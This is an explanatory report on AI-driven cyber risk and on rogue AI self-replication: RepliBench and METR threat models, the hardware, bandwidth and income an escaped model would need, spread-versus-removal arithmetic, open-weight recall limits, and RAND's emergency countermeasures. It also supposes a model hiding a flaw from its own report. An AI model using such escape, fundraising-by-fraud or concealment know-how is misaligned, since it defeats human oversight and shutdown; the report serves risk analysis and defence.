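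IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* is the source of the explanations for Microsoft and Apple. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the aviation failure, which grounded flights across the country, to replacing cables rather than repairing software. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC that nobody had fully explained the outages. Hurried repairs probably contributed to some of the outages, but the evidence does not show that they caused all of them.

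### Which defenders gain

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the balance between attack and defence varies between organisations. Well-funded defenders may gain from AI, while organisations with old systems and few specialists face stronger attackers without being able to use the same tools. The paper cites Google's Big Sleep agent, which in July 2025 found a critical flaw, previously known only to attackers, in the SQLite database. The developers repaired the flaw before anyone could use it.

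The PHP figures fit this account. Large software companies and managed hosting firms can repair millions of systems at once. Banks have money and specialists but also many connected systems to test, and factories often have old equipment and no time to stop it for repairs. A misaligned AI system looking for any computer it could use would find many whose owners are slow to repair them.

A defender also has to trust its own AI. A misaligned model searching a bank's code could report 99 flaws and withhold one, and its results would look excellent unless another developer's model found the missing flaw.

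### Rebuilding after an attack

Repairing damage depends heavily on having clean copies of software and data. When the NotPetya malware struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, staff rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. They recovered the records that controlled access to the network only because a power cut had disconnected a server in Ghana before the malware reached it. A backup deliberately kept offline would have served the same purpose.

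Companies would recover more slowly if an attack hit many at once, because they would need the same specialists. If a country's specialists could rebuild 50 large companies at a time, and each took five weeks, as Jaguar Land Rover did, rebuilding 1,000 would take nearly two years. Specialists would presumably help banks and power companies first, leaving many manufacturers to wait.

Recovery would be even harder if the attacker kept returning. Changing a stolen password shuts out an intruder who relied on it, but an AI system running on computers beyond the victim's reach could look for another way in.

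### What a copied AI system needs

An AI system needs its parameters, the numbers that training produced, to keep running without its developer. Copying a small program that sends requests to the developer's servers is much easier, but the system would still stop when the developer switched off the model. OpenAI's agents ran programs on Hugging Face's machines in July 2026, but the models directing them were still running at OpenAI.

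Kimi K3, for example, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a compressed form that developers often use, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours, and the developer of a closed model might notice the transfer.

The copy would then need 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its parameters. They would cost about $1,300 a day at $3 an hour per chip. At 700 watts each, they would use roughly as much electricity as ten American homes, not counting cooling. One such installation could run many agents at once. Smaller models would need much less hardware but would usually be worse at earning money and avoiding detection.

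### Tests of self-replication

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests parts of this process separately: obtaining money and computers, copying a model's parameters, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had such a chance in nine groups. Models could rent servers and copy parameters past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

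AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. It said that attempts were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and that it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. The tests were simplified, and real sellers can reject a false identity or disconnect a customer. However, the results predate the large improvements in cyberattack skill in 2026, so they are weak evidence about what the newest models could do.

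An earlier METR analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), considered what might happen after AI systems escaped. In its scenario, the systems earn money, for instance through email fraud, and spend it on chips to run more copies of themselves. They could rent or buy the chips through front companies and spread them across many hidden sites. METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to a large population of copies and thought that authorities would struggle to shut down the hidden ones.

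METR wrote its analysis when AI agents could do far less, so it is mainly useful for identifying what a misaligned AI system would have to do. Earning income looks like the step most likely to fail, because copies of the system would compete with human criminals and with legitimate businesses using newer models, and banks would close accounts that they linked to fraud.

### Whether copies can spread faster than people remove them

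Suppose the copies would double every ten days if nobody removed any, and that removal alone would halve them every seven days. Over 70 days they would double seven times and halve ten times, a net of three halvings. So 1,000 copies would fall to 125, halving about every 23 days.

If copying instead doubled the population every seven days and removal halved it every ten, the net effect would be a doubling about every 23 days. The same 1,000 copies would become 8,000 in 70 days. A fairly small change in either rate can determine whether the population dies out or keeps growing.

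Growth depends mostly on money and access to chips. If a seller required a month's rent in advance, a new installation like the Kimi K3 example would cost about $39,000 to start. For the number of installations to double in ten days, each one would have to earn that $39,000 plus its own rent, or about $5,200 a day. Stolen computing power would cost nothing, but its owner might notice the missing capacity or a higher electricity bill.

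Removing copies of the AI system depends on how quickly people find them and whether the companies and countries hosting them cooperate. Copies may leave similar traces, so investigators who find one could find many others at once. Removal would probably slow once the copies that were easiest to remove were gone, much as the installation of PHP patches slowed. If the number of copies kept halving every 23 days, nearly all of 1,000 copies would be gone in about eight months, but a few in uncooperative places could last much longer.

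Over time, software companies would also fix the flaws that the copies used, and newer models would take over some of the work that paid for the copies' chips. Copies that could improve themselves might keep up, but this would take more computing power and make them easier for investigators to notice.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can withdraw a closed model as long as the model's parameters remain on computers the developer controls. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The episode showed that a developer could recall a model quickly, but the recall also took a useful tool away from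 defenders.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because its developer cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards. A misaligned system built on such a model would not have to steal its parameters, and it could look like one of many legitimate installations. However, defenders could study the same model to learn how it usually attacks.

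AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. It completed an average of 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The American models were tested with their safeguards off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

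Kimi K3's average was close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. That fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. A developer that finds a dangerous skill in a closed model may therefore have only months to help defenders before others can download a model with a similar skill. The gap looked wider on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, where Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20.

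### An AI system that cuts its own power

An AI system that disabled electricity or communications would also harm itself, because its copies depend on both. Data centres usually have generators, but these need fuel deliveries in a long blackout.

People who expect an AI takeover reply that the system could wait until it no longer needed humans, or damage only infrastructure it didn't need. It might stop a rival's data centre while leaving its own supplier alone, or cause a blackout in a region where it had no copies.

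Both strategies have drawbacks. While the system waits, an update could close its route into a network, or an investigator could discover it. Knowing exactly what to spare would also be difficult, because even companies overlook some of their own dependencies. In 2023, Toyota discovered that its backup shared the weakness that had stopped its main system.

This dependence on infrastructure makes deliberate destruction a poor way to gain lasting control, but an AI could still cause damage. An agent focused only on finishing a task might damage systems its copies will need later, and a badly informed one could cause a blackout by mistake.

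### Emergency responses

The first response to a hostile AI system would be narrow. The developer could shut down the model, a cloud company could disconnect the servers running it, and a bank could freeze the accounts that paid for them. These measures would cause little disruption if there were few copies of the model and the owners of the computers running them cooperated.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, examines three drastic options that governments could use if an uncontrolled AI system had already spread around the world.

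| Option | Intended effect | Main costs and difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids | Long blackouts, a danger of nuclear war, and shielded computers that might survive |
| A worldwide internet shutdown | Copies lose contact with one another and with their targets | Payments and deliveries stop, and operators in many countries have to cooperate |
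| Specialised AI or self-spreading programs | They hunt the copies or compete with them for computers | They could damage legitimate systems or escape control themselves |

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may be insufficient. An internet shutdown would also hinder the people carrying it out, who would need other ways to communicate and a plan for reconnecting clean systems. Copies of the AI on disconnected computers could resume work when the connection returned.

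Governments would probably have to decide whether to order a shutdown before they knew how many copies of the AI existed or what the copies intended to do. If the number of copies was doubling every 23 days, waiting a month would leave about 2.4 times as many to remove. But a shutdown would certainly stop payments and deliveries, and it might be unnecessary if the copies were already running out of money.
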